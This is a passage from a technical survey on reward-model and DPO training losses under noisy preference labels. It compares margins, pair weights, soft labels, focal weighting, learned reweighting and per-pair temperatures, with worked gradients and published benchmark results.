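- A clear pair with similarity 0.3 and a gap of 4 would have a margin of 0.16, which raises it from 0.018 to 0.021.
- A disputed pair with similarity 0.9 and a gap of −4 would have the largest margin, 0.94, but its update is already close to the maximum.

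Most of the extra gradient would go to close pairs, which should get the least of it when the data is noisy because their labels are the least reliable.

The actual margins follow difficulty less directly. The transport calculation avoids matching similar responses, and the rejected response paired with a chosen response is often among the most similar in the batch because it answers the same prompt. It may therefore count for little in the margin. The scale of the margins is also unclear. The printed definitions give each response a total weight of 1/B, so no margin could exceed 1/B, or about 0.008 in a batch of 128. Margins that small would hardly change the loss, which suggests that the implementation uses a larger scale.

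APLOT is the only one of the three methods from 2025 whose developers tested it with wrong preference labels. Li and colleagues took 20,000 of Skywork's pairs, added 20% label noise and measured accuracy on three tests. PosReg is another regularised variant of the plain loss.

| Loss | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.5% | 72.9% | 72.7% | 72.4% |
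| Label smoothing | 70.6% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 72.8% |
| Fixed margin | 70.4% | 77.6% | 73.9% | 74.0% |
| PosReg | 71.1% | 79.2% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| APLOT | 71.8% | 81.8% | 74.9% | 76.2% |

Most of APLOT's lead over the plain loss comes from HHH-Alignment. The scores on that test are consistent with 192 questions, so the difference there is about 17 answers. On Unified-Feedback the lead is only 0.3 points. Li and colleagues don't report results for the same 20,000 pairs without noise, so we can't tell how much the wrong labels reduced accuracy under each loss. Their main experiment used different data, a smaller model and no added noise, and APLOT's average lead over the plain loss on the same three tests was 7.4 points, compared with 3.8 in the noisy experiment. APLOT may train better reward models in these settings with or without noise.

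APLOT's advantage also depends on the setting. After full training on the Skywork data, an 8-billion-parameter APLOT model scored 92.1% on RewardBench, compared with 91.8% for a plain Bradley-Terry model of the same size.

Li and colleagues then used their reward models to select responses. As the number of candidates per prompt rose to 405, the responses picked by APLOT kept improving, while those picked by several other reward models levelled off or got worse. They measured quality with a larger reward model from the developers of the training data, which may share some of the data's errors. In PPO training, a policy's average score across nine benchmarks rose from 55.7 to 56.9 with Skywork's own reward model and to 58.6 with APLOT's.

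### Comparing one preference with another

People may find it hard to rate the strength of a preference consistently but easier to say which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu and colleagues turn such answers into margins. Suppose that an annotator prefers A to B and C to D, and judges the first preference to be stronger. The gap between A and B should then exceed the gap between C and D, so the current gap of the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger one:

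−log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak).

The gradient treats Δ_weak as a constant. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

This loss would work for an ordinary reward model, but all the experiments use DPO, which replaces the reward model's score with an implicit reward. The margins made DPO training unstable, because as each pair's reward gap grows, so does the margin required of another pair. Chittepu and colleagues therefore limited the margins to between 0 and 10 and computed them from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

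Only the stronger pair in each comparison produces an update. The default set-up of Chittepu and colleagues has twice as many comparisons as preference pairs, so each pair appears in four comparisons on average. If the comparisons are random, the pairs with the strongest preferences are the stronger ones in almost all four, middling pairs in about two, and the weakest in almost none. The method therefore trains least on pairs with weak preferences, and some of its effect could come from this selection instead of from the margins. To study the effect of sampling, Chittepu and colleagues also built a version in which every pair is the stronger one equally often.

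They trained Llama models with 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which AI models had scored each response. They derived the strength comparisons from those scores. The table shows the DPO results. The last column shows how each policy's responses compared with those of plain DPO, as judged by a larger reward model.

| DPO variant | Held-out accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
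| Plain | 71.2% | 75.5% | – |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
| Margin from the AI scores | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| Strength comparisons, random | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% |
| Strength comparisons, equal | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% |

Random comparisons gave about the same win rate as the scores, since the 1.1-point difference is within the uncertainty of either figure. Comparisons had a larger advantage when GPT-4.1 judged them for a set of only 5,000 pairs. The DPO policy then won 62.2% of the time, against 56.9% with score-based margins, although its accuracy on held-out pairs was no better than with plain DPO.

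Adaptive margins may not be the main reason for the 80.0% accuracy in the bottom row. When Chittepu and colleagues replaced the strength labels with coin flips, this accuracy rose slightly. They conclude that the gain may come mainly from how often weak preferences appear in training. However, the win rates of both versions fell with random labels, so the strength labels carried useful information for the policy.

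A second noise test, which made reversals more likely when two preferences were similar in strength, fits poorly with that result. At the noisiest setting, even preferences two points apart in strength were ordered correctly only 53% of the time, yet the DPO win rates were at least as high as at the mildest setting. Both tests corrupted only the comparisons of strength. None of the experiments reversed the preference labels, so the method's resistance to ordinary label noise is unknown.

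Chittepu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error of a linear reward model trained with margins. The bound contains the term √(Σ 1/m_i²), where m_i is the margin of pair i, so very small margins loosen it. One pair with a margin of 0.01 adds as much to the sum as 10,000 pairs with a margin of 1. Larger margins raise the training loss, which is another term in the bound, especially on labels that the model cannot fit. The proof assumes fixed, positive margins. Their own method doesn't meet this condition, and they use the bound only as intuition. Still, it describes a real trade-off for noisy data, where doubtful pairs should have small margins.

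### Probabilities that don't sum to one

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities of the two possible labels, σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ), sum to 1. With a margin m, the terms become σ(Δ − m) and σ(−Δ − m), which sum to less than 1. When the gap Δ is zero, the sum is 0.54 for m = 1 and 0.09 for m = 3.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that the margin loss isn't based on an account of how people produce ratings. Developers have to set each margin by hand and choose new values whenever a dataset uses a different rating scale. They can't fit the margins by minimising the loss, because lowering m always lowers −log σ(Δ − m), so the fit would push every margin toward minus infinity.

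The objection matters little to a developer who only wants to rank responses, because support vector machines and other classifiers use margins successfully without a probability model. It matters more when the developer also uses the size of the reward gap, as in policy training.

One way to repair the model is to let annotators call a tie and give that outcome the missing probability. At a gap of zero and m = 1, they would then prefer A 27% of the time, prefer B 27% of the time and call a tie 46% of the time. The margin now sets how strong a preference must be before an annotator reports it. Developers can estimate it from the data, because a margin that is too low predicts too few ties.

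### Learning the thresholds from the ratings

Afsharrad and colleagues extend this idea to a full rating scale with ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. HelpSteer2 ratings have seven levels, from "A is significantly worse" through "about the same" to "A is significantly better". Six thresholds divide the range of reward gaps into seven intervals, one for each rating. The model assumes that an annotator perceives the true gap plus random error and reports the rating whose interval contains the result. The probabilities of the seven ratings sum to 1, and training fits the thresholds together with the scores.

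Suppose that a rating in favour of A corresponds to the interval from a to b. Its probability is σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ), and differentiating the negative logarithm gives an update strength of

σ(a − Δ) − σ(Δ − b).

The first term is the update of a margin loss with m = a. The second term reduces the gap when it approaches or passes the upper threshold. The top rating has no upper threshold, so its loss is exactly the margin loss with a learned margin.

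For example, let "slightly better" cover gaps from 0.5 to 1.5 and "significantly better" cover everything above 3.

| Reward gap Δ | Update strength, "slightly better" | Update strength, "significantly better" |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0.440 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.881 |
| 4 | −0.895 | 0.269 |

The loss for a "slightly better" label is now lowest at a gap of 1, halfway between its thresholds, whereas a margin loss would keep widening the gap indefinitely. This limits how far the network can memorise a weak preference that points the wrong way. It does not reduce the effect of a reversed label that contradicts the current scores, because at a gap of −4 the gradients for both ratings are still almost at full strength.

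The thresholds and scores can also grow together without limit if the model places every training pair in the correct interval, because doubling them all then lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalizing the squared thresholds. Their best version also makes the scale symmetric, so that preferring A and preferring B to the same degree have matching thresholds.

Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy for the symmetric version and for two methods that use the same ratings with hand-set numbers.

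| Base model and data | Margin | Soft labels | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7% | 70.0% | 76.4% |

Learned thresholds beat hand-set margins in five of the six rows and tied in the other. Multiplying the loss by the preference strength did better than learned thresholds with Mistral on both datasets. On RM-Bench, a test with subtler differences between responses, learned thresholds beat margins in four of six cases. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the comparison does not include the plain loss.

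The model that learned its thresholds during training predicted the human ratings better than the margin-trained model did. To compare them fairly, Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to the finished margin-trained model without changing its scores. On 448 new pairs from HelpSteer2, its predictions were within one level of the human rating 48.7% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the model with learned thresholds. Although the margins came from the ratings, the resulting score gaps were a poor measure of preference strength.

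Their comparison of mistakes is harder to interpret. When the plain reward model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the rejected response higher by 3.83 on average, compared with 0.50 for the model with learned thresholds. But the penalty on the thresholds also keeps that model's scores small, while nothing similar limits the plain model's scores. The difference may mostly reflect scale, and dividing each model's errors by its typical gap would make the comparison fairer.

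### Thresholds trained on noisy ratings

Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted the HelpSteer2 ratings in two ways and retrained the Llama model with symmetric thresholds. In one test, they replaced a share of the ratings with random levels. In the other, they moved ratings one level up or down, with equal probability, to imitate annotators who misjudge the scale. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

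| Share of ratings changed | Random level | One level up or down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

Replacing ratings at random reverses fewer than half of the affected preferences, because a random draw from seven levels lands on the wrong side of the scale three times in seven. Replacing 25% of the ratings therefore reverses about 11% of the preferences and turns another 4% into ties, and replacing 50% reverses about 21%. The first two noisy rows thus correspond to binary flip rates of roughly 0.1 and 0.2.

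At the lower of these rates, accuracy fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench but was almost unchanged on RM-Bench (0.655, against 0.654 without noise). At the higher rate, it fell by 8.6 points on RewardBench and 2.5 points on RM-Bench. Some of these differences may be due to chance. In the last column, the model with every rating shifted scored 3.8 points higher than the one with three-quarters shifted, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs.

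Shifting ratings by one level had little effect, even across the whole dataset. Afsharrad and colleagues describe this noise as systematic and say the learned thresholds absorb it. However, they chose the direction of each shift at random, so the errors largely cancel out. An annotator who always rates one level too high would be a harder test. A one-level shift also can't reverse a preference. At worst, it turns "slightly better" into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. The result therefore shows that the method tolerates imprecise ratings of strength, but not whether it tolerates labels that favour the wrong response.

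Afsharrad and colleagues measured a rate of decline for those labels, but they did not train with the plain loss, hand-set margins or soft labels on the same corrupted ratings, so there is no baseline for comparison.

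## Weighting and removing pairs

A margin changes how large a reward gap a pair requires. A pair weight w leaves that requirement alone and multiplies the pair's whole loss:

ℓ_w(Δ) = −w log σ(Δ).

Multiplying a pair's loss by a weight w makes its update strength wσ(−Δ). A weight of 3 is equivalent to including the pair three times, and a weight of 0 removes it from the data.

### What a weight can change

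Changing a pair's weight, as long as it stays positive, does not change the best gap for that pair alone, which is 1.10 for a soft label of 0.75 and has no finite value for a hard label. Weights matter only when pairs compete. Suppose two annotators prefer A to B and one prefers B to A. The unweighted loss is lowest at a gap of log 2, or 0.69. Halving the weight of the label for B raises the gap to log 4, or 1.39. Labels on different pairs compete in the same way when the responses are similar, because one network has to fit them all. They also compete for training time, since most reward models train for only one pass over the data.

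The ratios between weights matter much more than their overall size. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so doubling every weight has almost no effect.

Weights can limit the damage from wrong labels better than margins, which hardly change the update at very negative gaps. At a gap of −4, the unweighted update strength is 0.982. A weight of 3 raises it to 2.95, and a weight of 0.1 lowers it to 0.098. A developer who knows which labels are doubtful can therefore remove most of their influence, even when they strongly contradict the scores.

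Giving a mislabelled pair a small weight only delays memorisation, whereas removing the pair prevents it. With a weight of 0.1, the network needs roughly ten times as many updates to reach the same reward gap if nothing else in the data contradicts the wrong label.

### Weights and soft labels

A soft label q also reduces the influence of a doubtful pair. For q above 0.5, its loss splits into two parts:

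ℓ_q(Δ) = (2q−1)[−log σ(Δ)] + (1−q)[−log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ)].

The first part is the plain loss with a weight of 2q−1, which is 0.5 at q = 0.75. The second part is lowest when the two scores are equal, so it pulls them together.

| Reward gap Δ | Update strength, plain loss | Update strength, weight 0.5 | Update strength, soft label 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.491 | 0.732 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
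| 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.009 | −0.232 |

The pull is zero when the gap is zero, so weights and soft labels have the same effect at the start of training, but their effects diverge as the scores spread out. When the label contradicts the scores, the weight halves the update, while the soft label reduces it by only a quarter. Once the network has fitted the label, the gap keeps growing under the weight but shrinks under the soft label. Weights are therefore better at limiting the effect of a wrong label that the rest of the data contradicts, and soft labels are better at preventing overconfidence.

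At q = 0.5, the hard label's weight is zero, which is equivalent to removing the pair. The soft label still trains the model to give the two responses equal scores. Removing evenly split pairs therefore discards evidence that two responses are about equally good, and Liu and colleagues found that including some tied pairs improved their reward models.

Removing pairs discards less information when their labels are more doubtful. When two responses are close, a label that is correct with probability q carries about (2q−1)² as much information as a label that is certainly correct. At q = 0.6 this is 4%, so a developer loses little by removing the pair. At q = 0.8 it is 36%, so it is better to reduce the pair's weight than to remove it.

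### Weighting by preference strength

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA tested weights based on human ratings in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). Three to five annotators compared the two responses in each pair and rated one as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3) than the other. They could not call a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. The instructions told them to prefer the shorter response if the two seemed otherwise equal, so some "slightly better" labels reflect this rule.

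To clean the data, NVIDIA then kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and rounded their average to the nearest whole number. The sign of a rating showed which response the annotator preferred. NVIDIA removed the 10% of pairs whose three ratings spanned more than two points and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. For example, ratings of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, so NVIDIA removed pairs with these ratings even though two of the three annotators agreed. A soft label of two-thirds would have kept such a pair in training, with the loss lowest at a reward gap of 0.69.

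Cleaning left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise is automatic, because the cleaning selects ratings that agree.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared three losses on these pairs: the plain loss, a margin loss with m equal to the preference strength, and a "scaled" loss that multiplies the plain loss by the preference strength. They started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In a second set of runs, they first trained the model by regression to predict helpfulness ratings of single responses. The table shows scores on RewardBench.

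| Loss | Without regression training | After regression training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The regression model scored 93.0 before any preference training, so only the scaled loss improved on it. Extrapolating from the regression model's parameters through those of the scaled model raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the RewardBench leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

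The advantage of scaling is small but appears in both columns. Without regression training, it came from two of the test's four categories, with scaling beating the plain loss by 3.2 points on difficult chat questions and 2.7 on safety, but scoring 1.9 lower on reasoning. Sampling error from the choice of test questions is about 0.6 points for each overall score. The researchers also used RewardBench to select their results, saving several versions of each model and reporting the one that scored highest on it.

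### Errors among slight preferences

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that scaling also makes training more robust to annotation errors. They argue that people make more mistakes when one response is only slightly better, and these pairs have the smallest weights. Their example losses show how differently the three methods treat the ratings:

| Reward gap Δ | Rating | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
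|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Much better | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 |
| −3 | Slightly better | 3.049 | 4.018 | 3.049 |
| −3 | Much better | 3.049 | 6.002 | 9.146 |

When the model strongly disagrees with a label, the scaled loss is three times as large for "much better" as for "slightly better", while the margin loss is only 1.5 times as large. The two losses differ even more in their gradients, which determine the updates, and only scaling gives the more reliable label much more influence. At a gap of −3, the update strength rises from 0.982 for "slightly better" to 0.998 for "much better" with the margin loss, and from 0.953 to 2.858 with the scaled loss.

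Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of slight and strong preferences, with 20% of the slight labels wrong and 2% of the strong ones. Wrong labels then have 11% of the total weight under the plain loss and 6.5% under the scaled loss. If annotators instead misclick on 10% of pairs regardless of preference strength, wrong labels have 10% of the weight under both losses, so scaling gives no protection. A misclick that records "much better" for the wrong response also has triple weight under the scaled loss.

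The ratings contain some indirect evidence that slight preferences are less reliable. Annotators slightly preferred the second response in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. The two stronger ratings combined were split much more evenly, at 23.1% and 21.7%. A bias from presentation order would produce this pattern, because it can change the result of a close comparison but rarely a clear one. However, the second response may also have come from better models more often.

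The experiment is a weak test of noise resistance because NVIDIA had already removed the noisiest pairs, including those with the errors that would hurt the scaled loss most. If one of three annotators misclicks on an obvious pair, for example, the ratings might be 3, 3 and −3, and NVIDIA would remove the pair because the ratings differ so widely. NVIDIA also removed the pairs that averaged zero, but these would have had a weight of zero under the scaled loss anyway.

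Restoring the pairs whose ratings varied widely lowered the best scaled model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and averaging all the ratings instead of the three most similar lowered it further, to 92.3. Removing pairs therefore mattered about as much as the choice of loss, and it still helped with scaling.

The researchers also trained policies with DPO using all three losses, and the differences were negligible. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison with a reference model, the DPO policies won 40.4% of the time with the plain loss, 41.1% with the margin and 41.0% with scaling, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. NVIDIA used its best reward model to train policies by reinforcement learning, so those runs don't show whether the scaled loss leads to better policies than the plain loss.

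### Larger multipliers

The AI company INF used a steeper scale for its 70-billion-parameter reward model, INF-ORM. It had GPT-4o rate how much better the chosen response was in each of Skywork's 80,000 pairs. A pair gets a weight of 1 for "slightly better", 3 for "better" and 10 for "much better", so one wrong "much better" label has as much weight as ten correct "slightly better" labels. The scale has no rating for pairs whose rejected response is better, so a reversed label still gets a weight of at least 1.

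Steep weights also make training depend on fewer pairs. A simple weighted average over equal numbers of pairs with weights 1, 2 and 3 is about as precise as an unweighted average over 86% as many pairs. With weights 1, 3 and 10, the figure is 59%. The weights therefore need to carry useful information just to make up for this loss.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tests INF's multipliers on role-play conversations. Six experts rated each response as good, normal or bad, and a rating counted only if at least two agreed. The multiplier was 1 if both responses had the same rating, 3 if their ratings were adjacent and 10 if one was good and the other bad. The paper calls the multiplier a margin, but it multiplies the whole loss.

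The multipliers produced modest gains. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on role-play data, they raised pair accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. An average of four measures, which also covered picking the best and worst of several responses, rose from 63.5 to 64.2. With an equal amount of general data added, pair accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.3% and the average from 66.3 to 67.9. The general pairs had no quality ratings. If they all had a weight of 1, the multipliers also shifted training toward the role-play data, which may explain the larger gains on the mixture.

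### Weights that favour hard pairs

Focal weighting gives more influence to pairs the model gets wrong. It comes from a 2017 method for detecting objects in images, where easy background regions greatly outnumber the objects. For a preference pair, it multiplies the loss by (1−p)^γ, where p = σ(Δ) is the predicted probability of the recorded label and γ controls the strength of the weighting.

This is dangerous with noisy labels, because a reversed label looks like a hard pair. The focal weight depends on the gap, so differentiating the loss gives an extra term, and the update strength is

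(1−p)^γ [(1−p) − γp log p].

With γ = 2, the gradient of the focal loss has magnitude 1.086 at a reward gap of −4 and only 0.000017 at a gap of 4. Offsetting one reversed label at a gap of −4 therefore takes more than 60,000 correct labels at a gap of 4, compared with about 55 under the plain loss.

Unlike a fixed weight, a focal weight also changes the fitted gap. If 90% of the labels on a pair favour A, the plain loss settles at a gap of 2.20. The focal loss with γ = 2 settles at about 0.82, because the minority labels gain weight as the gap grows. Label smoothing at 0.1 would shrink the gap less.

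*AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) combines focal weighting with a weight based on the square root of preference strength. If strength is rated from 1 to 3, the strength weights range only from 1 to 1.73, which is far too narrow to counteract the focal term when the label on a slight preference is reversed.

AdaJudge did better than simpler reward models on two benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, it scored 71.1 on RM-Bench, compared with 67.3 for a model that computed its score from the last token. Miao and colleagues trained both with the same loss to isolate the effect of AdaJudge's architecture, which combines information from across the response. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether focal weighting helped.

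### Weights learned during training

A second, smaller network can choose the weights while the main model trains. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, tested this with DPO, but their starting point applies equally to reward models. Suppose a share q of the recorded labels on a pair favour A. If labels for A have weight w_A and labels for B have weight w_B, the loss is lowest at

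Δ* = log(q/(1−q)) + log(w_A/w_B).

Random flips shrink the reward gap implied by the recorded labels, and a suitable ratio of weights can restore it. If all pairs have the same flip rate, weighting each label by the probability that it was not flipped is enough. At a flip rate of 0.1 and a true gap of 4, this probability is 99.8% for a label that favours the better response and 14% for one that favours the worse. The recorded labels alone give a gap of 2.05, and the weights add the remaining 1.95.

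These weights depend on the true gap, which is unknown. One substitute is to weight each pair by the model's predicted probability of the recorded label, σ(Δ). If the gradient treats this weight as a constant, the update strength at a gap of −4 falls from 0.982 to 0.018. A reversed label then does little harm but, as with the likelihood correction, the model is slow to correct its confident mistakes. Opposing labels on the same pair also produce equally large updates at every gap, so the gap keeps growing without limit in favor of the more common label.

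Qu and colleagues therefore trained a small network to set the weight from the implicit reward gap and the sum of the two implicit rewards. They had no clean labels to train it on, so they translated prompts from English into Chinese and back, and adjusted the weights so that the policy's preference between the two responses would stay the same after the rewording. They counted only pairs where the policy gave one response a probability of at least 60%. This consistency test can catch erratic preferences, but a policy that always favours longer answers would pass it.

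They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts and on HH-RLHF, after randomly flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. GPT-5.1 compared the method's responses to 800 prompts with those of plain DPO. In the table, a score of 1 means wins and losses were equal, and 2 would mean the method won every comparison. The third column gives the share of the total weight on flipped pairs, calculated from the average weights that Qu and colleagues report.

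| Data | Flipped pairs | Their share of total weight | Learned weights | Fixed weight σ(Δ) | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 10% | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| Summaries | 30% | 20% | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Summaries | 40% | 33% | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 15% | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.25 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 24% | 1.61 | 1.49 | 1.33 |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 39% | 1.24 | 1.20 | 1.22 |

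The network separated unflipped from flipped pairs less well as the noise increased. On the summaries, the average weights were 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped pairs at a flip rate of 20%, but 0.56 and 0.41 at 40%. On HH-RLHF at 40%, they were almost identical, at 0.52 and 0.50. This is a basic limitation of the approach, because the network computes the weights from the policy's implicit rewards, which the policy learned from the same noisy labels. HH-RLHF also had many doubtful labels before the researchers flipped any, so some of its "unflipped" pairs probably should have had low weights.

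Learned weights beat plain DPO in all six settings, but most of the benefit did not require a second network. With 800 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.03, so the learned weights were clearly better than the fixed rule in only two settings, the summaries with 40% flips and HH-RLHF with 30%. The results depended on the 60% threshold, which Qu and colleagues chose after comparing thresholds in these same settings. Raising it to 70% reduced the score on the summaries with 20% flips from 1.48 to 1.34, below the fixed rule.

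Another version trained the weight network on a small set of cleaner labels, which did not clearly help. The set contained 256 summary pairs or 512 HH-RLHF pairs, and the researchers corrected the labels that three language models all marked as wrong. This version's DPO scores were within 0.04 of the consistency method's in five of the six settings and 0.06 lower in the other.

Conservative DPO, the version with label smoothing, scored between 0.76 and 0.91, below plain DPO in every setting. Qu and colleagues set both its smoothing rate and robust DPO's assumed flip rate to the true flip rate. Robust DPO scored above plain DPO in every setting, which supports the case against smoothing at high flip rates.

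### Playing down ambiguous pairs

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce the influence of ambiguous pairs without explicit weights. It adds an adjustable margin to DPO and to SimPO, a DPO variant whose implicit reward is the average log-probability per token. The margin is larger for pairs with a large gap between the two responses' scores and smaller for pairs with a small or negative gap. A smaller margin weakens the update, so the method works like a weight that depends on the current scores.

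The reduction is small for pairs with no gap, where it should matter most. For a Llama model trained with SimPO, the margins ranged from about 2.75 to 4.5, and moving from the top of that range to the bottom reduces the update strength of such a pair only from 0.989 to 0.940. For a Mistral model, the margins ranged from about 0.23 to 0.28, and the same move reduces the update strength from 0.570 to 0.557.

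Sun and colleagues describe their method as label smoothing that adapts to each pair. It only partly resembles label smoothing, because a smaller margin weakens the update but never reverses it, so no finite reward gap minimizes the loss on an ambiguous pair. Their printed formula also turns a margin below the baseline into a negative smoothing rate when the chosen response scores higher, the opposite of what they intend. The formula matches the values of the two losses, but the similarity they describe is between the gradients.

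They tested the method on Mistral with 10% and 20% of the labels flipped. The scores are average win rates on two automated benchmarks.

| SimPO variant | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 26.9% | 24.9% | 23.1% |
| Unbiased loss | 27.1% | 25.9% | 24.1% |
| Adjustable margin | 29.0% | 26.3% | 24.7% |

The adjustable margin had the highest average at every noise level, but its lead over the fixed margin was largest without flipped labels, at 2.1 points, compared with 1.4 when 10% were flipped and 1.6 when 20% were. A method that specifically resisted wrong labels should gain more as their number grows. The original data also contained few pairs of similar quality, because each pair consisted of the best and worst of five responses as scored by a reward model.

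## Temperature, shared or set for each pair

A pair weight scales a pair's update by the same factor whatever the scores. A temperature τ instead divides the reward gap inside the loss,

ℓ_τ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ/τ),

so the update strength is σ(−Δ/τ)/τ.

| Reward gap Δ | Update strength, τ = 1 | Update strength, τ = 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.183 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.067 | 3.7 |

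At τ = 4, the gradient from the disputed pair falls by four-fifths and the gradient from the agreed pair rises. About 2.7 correct labels at a gap of 4 offset one reversed label at −4, compared with 55 under the plain loss.

### One temperature for all pairs

This protection disappears if every pair has the same temperature, because the scores grow to compensate. If a set of scores minimises the plain loss, four times those scores minimise the loss at τ = 4. Pairs with gaps of −4 and 4 under the plain loss then have gaps of −16 and 16, with update strengths of 0.245 and 0.0045. Both strengths are a quarter of their plain values, so the ratio is still 55 and the shared temperature hasn't helped separate good labels from bad.

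A shared temperature can still affect training. Scores usually start close together, and at τ = 4 they have to spread four times as far as at τ = 1 to give the same predictions. A short run or a penalty on large weights may keep them from spreading that far, which leaves predictions closer to 50% for both correct and incorrect labels. The larger scores also affect policy training unless the developer rescales them.

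Temperature can describe the labels as well as the loss. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates noisier labels by dividing the true reward gap by a temperature. If 90% of a pair's labels are correct, doubling the temperature lowers that share to 75%. Unlike random flips, this noise shrinks every gap in the same proportion, so multiplying the scores by a constant undoes the shrinkage, although the labels still carry less information. In a small simulated environment, the paper's method for repairing rewards worked as well at a label temperature of 1.1 as at 1, but worse at 2.

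### Why separate temperatures are different

If a share q of annotators prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by Δ = τ log(q/(1−q)), where τ is the temperature. Giving pairs different temperatures therefore changes their score gaps relative to one another, and rescaling the scores can't undo that.

Such differences may be real. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a model in which each annotator has a temperature that reflects how carefully they work. Suppose a careful annotator with τ = 1 prefers A 88% of the time and a less careful one with τ = 2 prefers A 73% of the time. Both rates fit a true gap of 2, but the plain loss would give an estimate between 1 and 2. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns a temperature for each group of values behind the annotations.

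*SP^2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a temperature for each pair is not equivalent to a fixed pair weight. As the last column of the table above shows, a weight would have to be 0.19 at a gap of −4 and 3.7 at a gap of 4 to imitate τ = 4. A high temperature on a doubtful pair therefore reduces a wrong label's effect on training while the scores contradict it, but increases that effect once the network has memorised the label.

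Developers can't choose each temperature by minimising ℓ_τ alone, because the loss on a disputed pair keeps falling toward 0.693 as τ grows, and the loss on an agreed pair falls toward zero as τ shrinks. Any method that learns temperatures therefore needs a further restriction.

### Adaptive preference scaling

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, derive a temperature for each pair from distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst case in a permitted range. For a pair with reward gap Δ, their loss is

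max over p of [−pΔ − τ₀ KL(p)], subject to KL(p) ≤ ρ₀,

where KL(p) is the KL divergence of the probabilities p and 1−p from an even split. Without the constraint, and with τ₀ = 1, this is the plain loss apart from a constant. The worst-case p is also the pair's update strength, so the constraint keeps updates from becoming either very weak or very strong.

Lagrangian duality, a standard way to replace a constraint with a penalty, turns the problem into

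min over τ ≥ τ₀ of [−τ log σ(Δ/τ) + (ρ₀ − log 2)τ].

The τ in front of the logarithm cancels the 1/τ in the gradient, which leaves an update strength of σ(−Δ/τ). At each training step, Hong and colleagues hold the scores fixed and adjust τ with three to five steps of Newton's method, starting from τ = 1 and keeping it between τ₀ and an upper limit τ_max. They then update the network. Policy training uses only the scores.

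Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero shows that |Δ|/τ has the same value for every pair, unless τ reaches one of its limits. At ρ₀ = 0.1 that value is 0.94, so τ is |Δ|/0.94. The table uses this ρ₀ and keeps τ between 0.1 and 4, the best settings in one of their DPO experiments.

| Reward gap Δ | Solved τ | Update strength, adaptive | Update strength, plain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4 | 0.731 | 0.982 |
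| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.280 | 0.378 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.269 | 0.018 |

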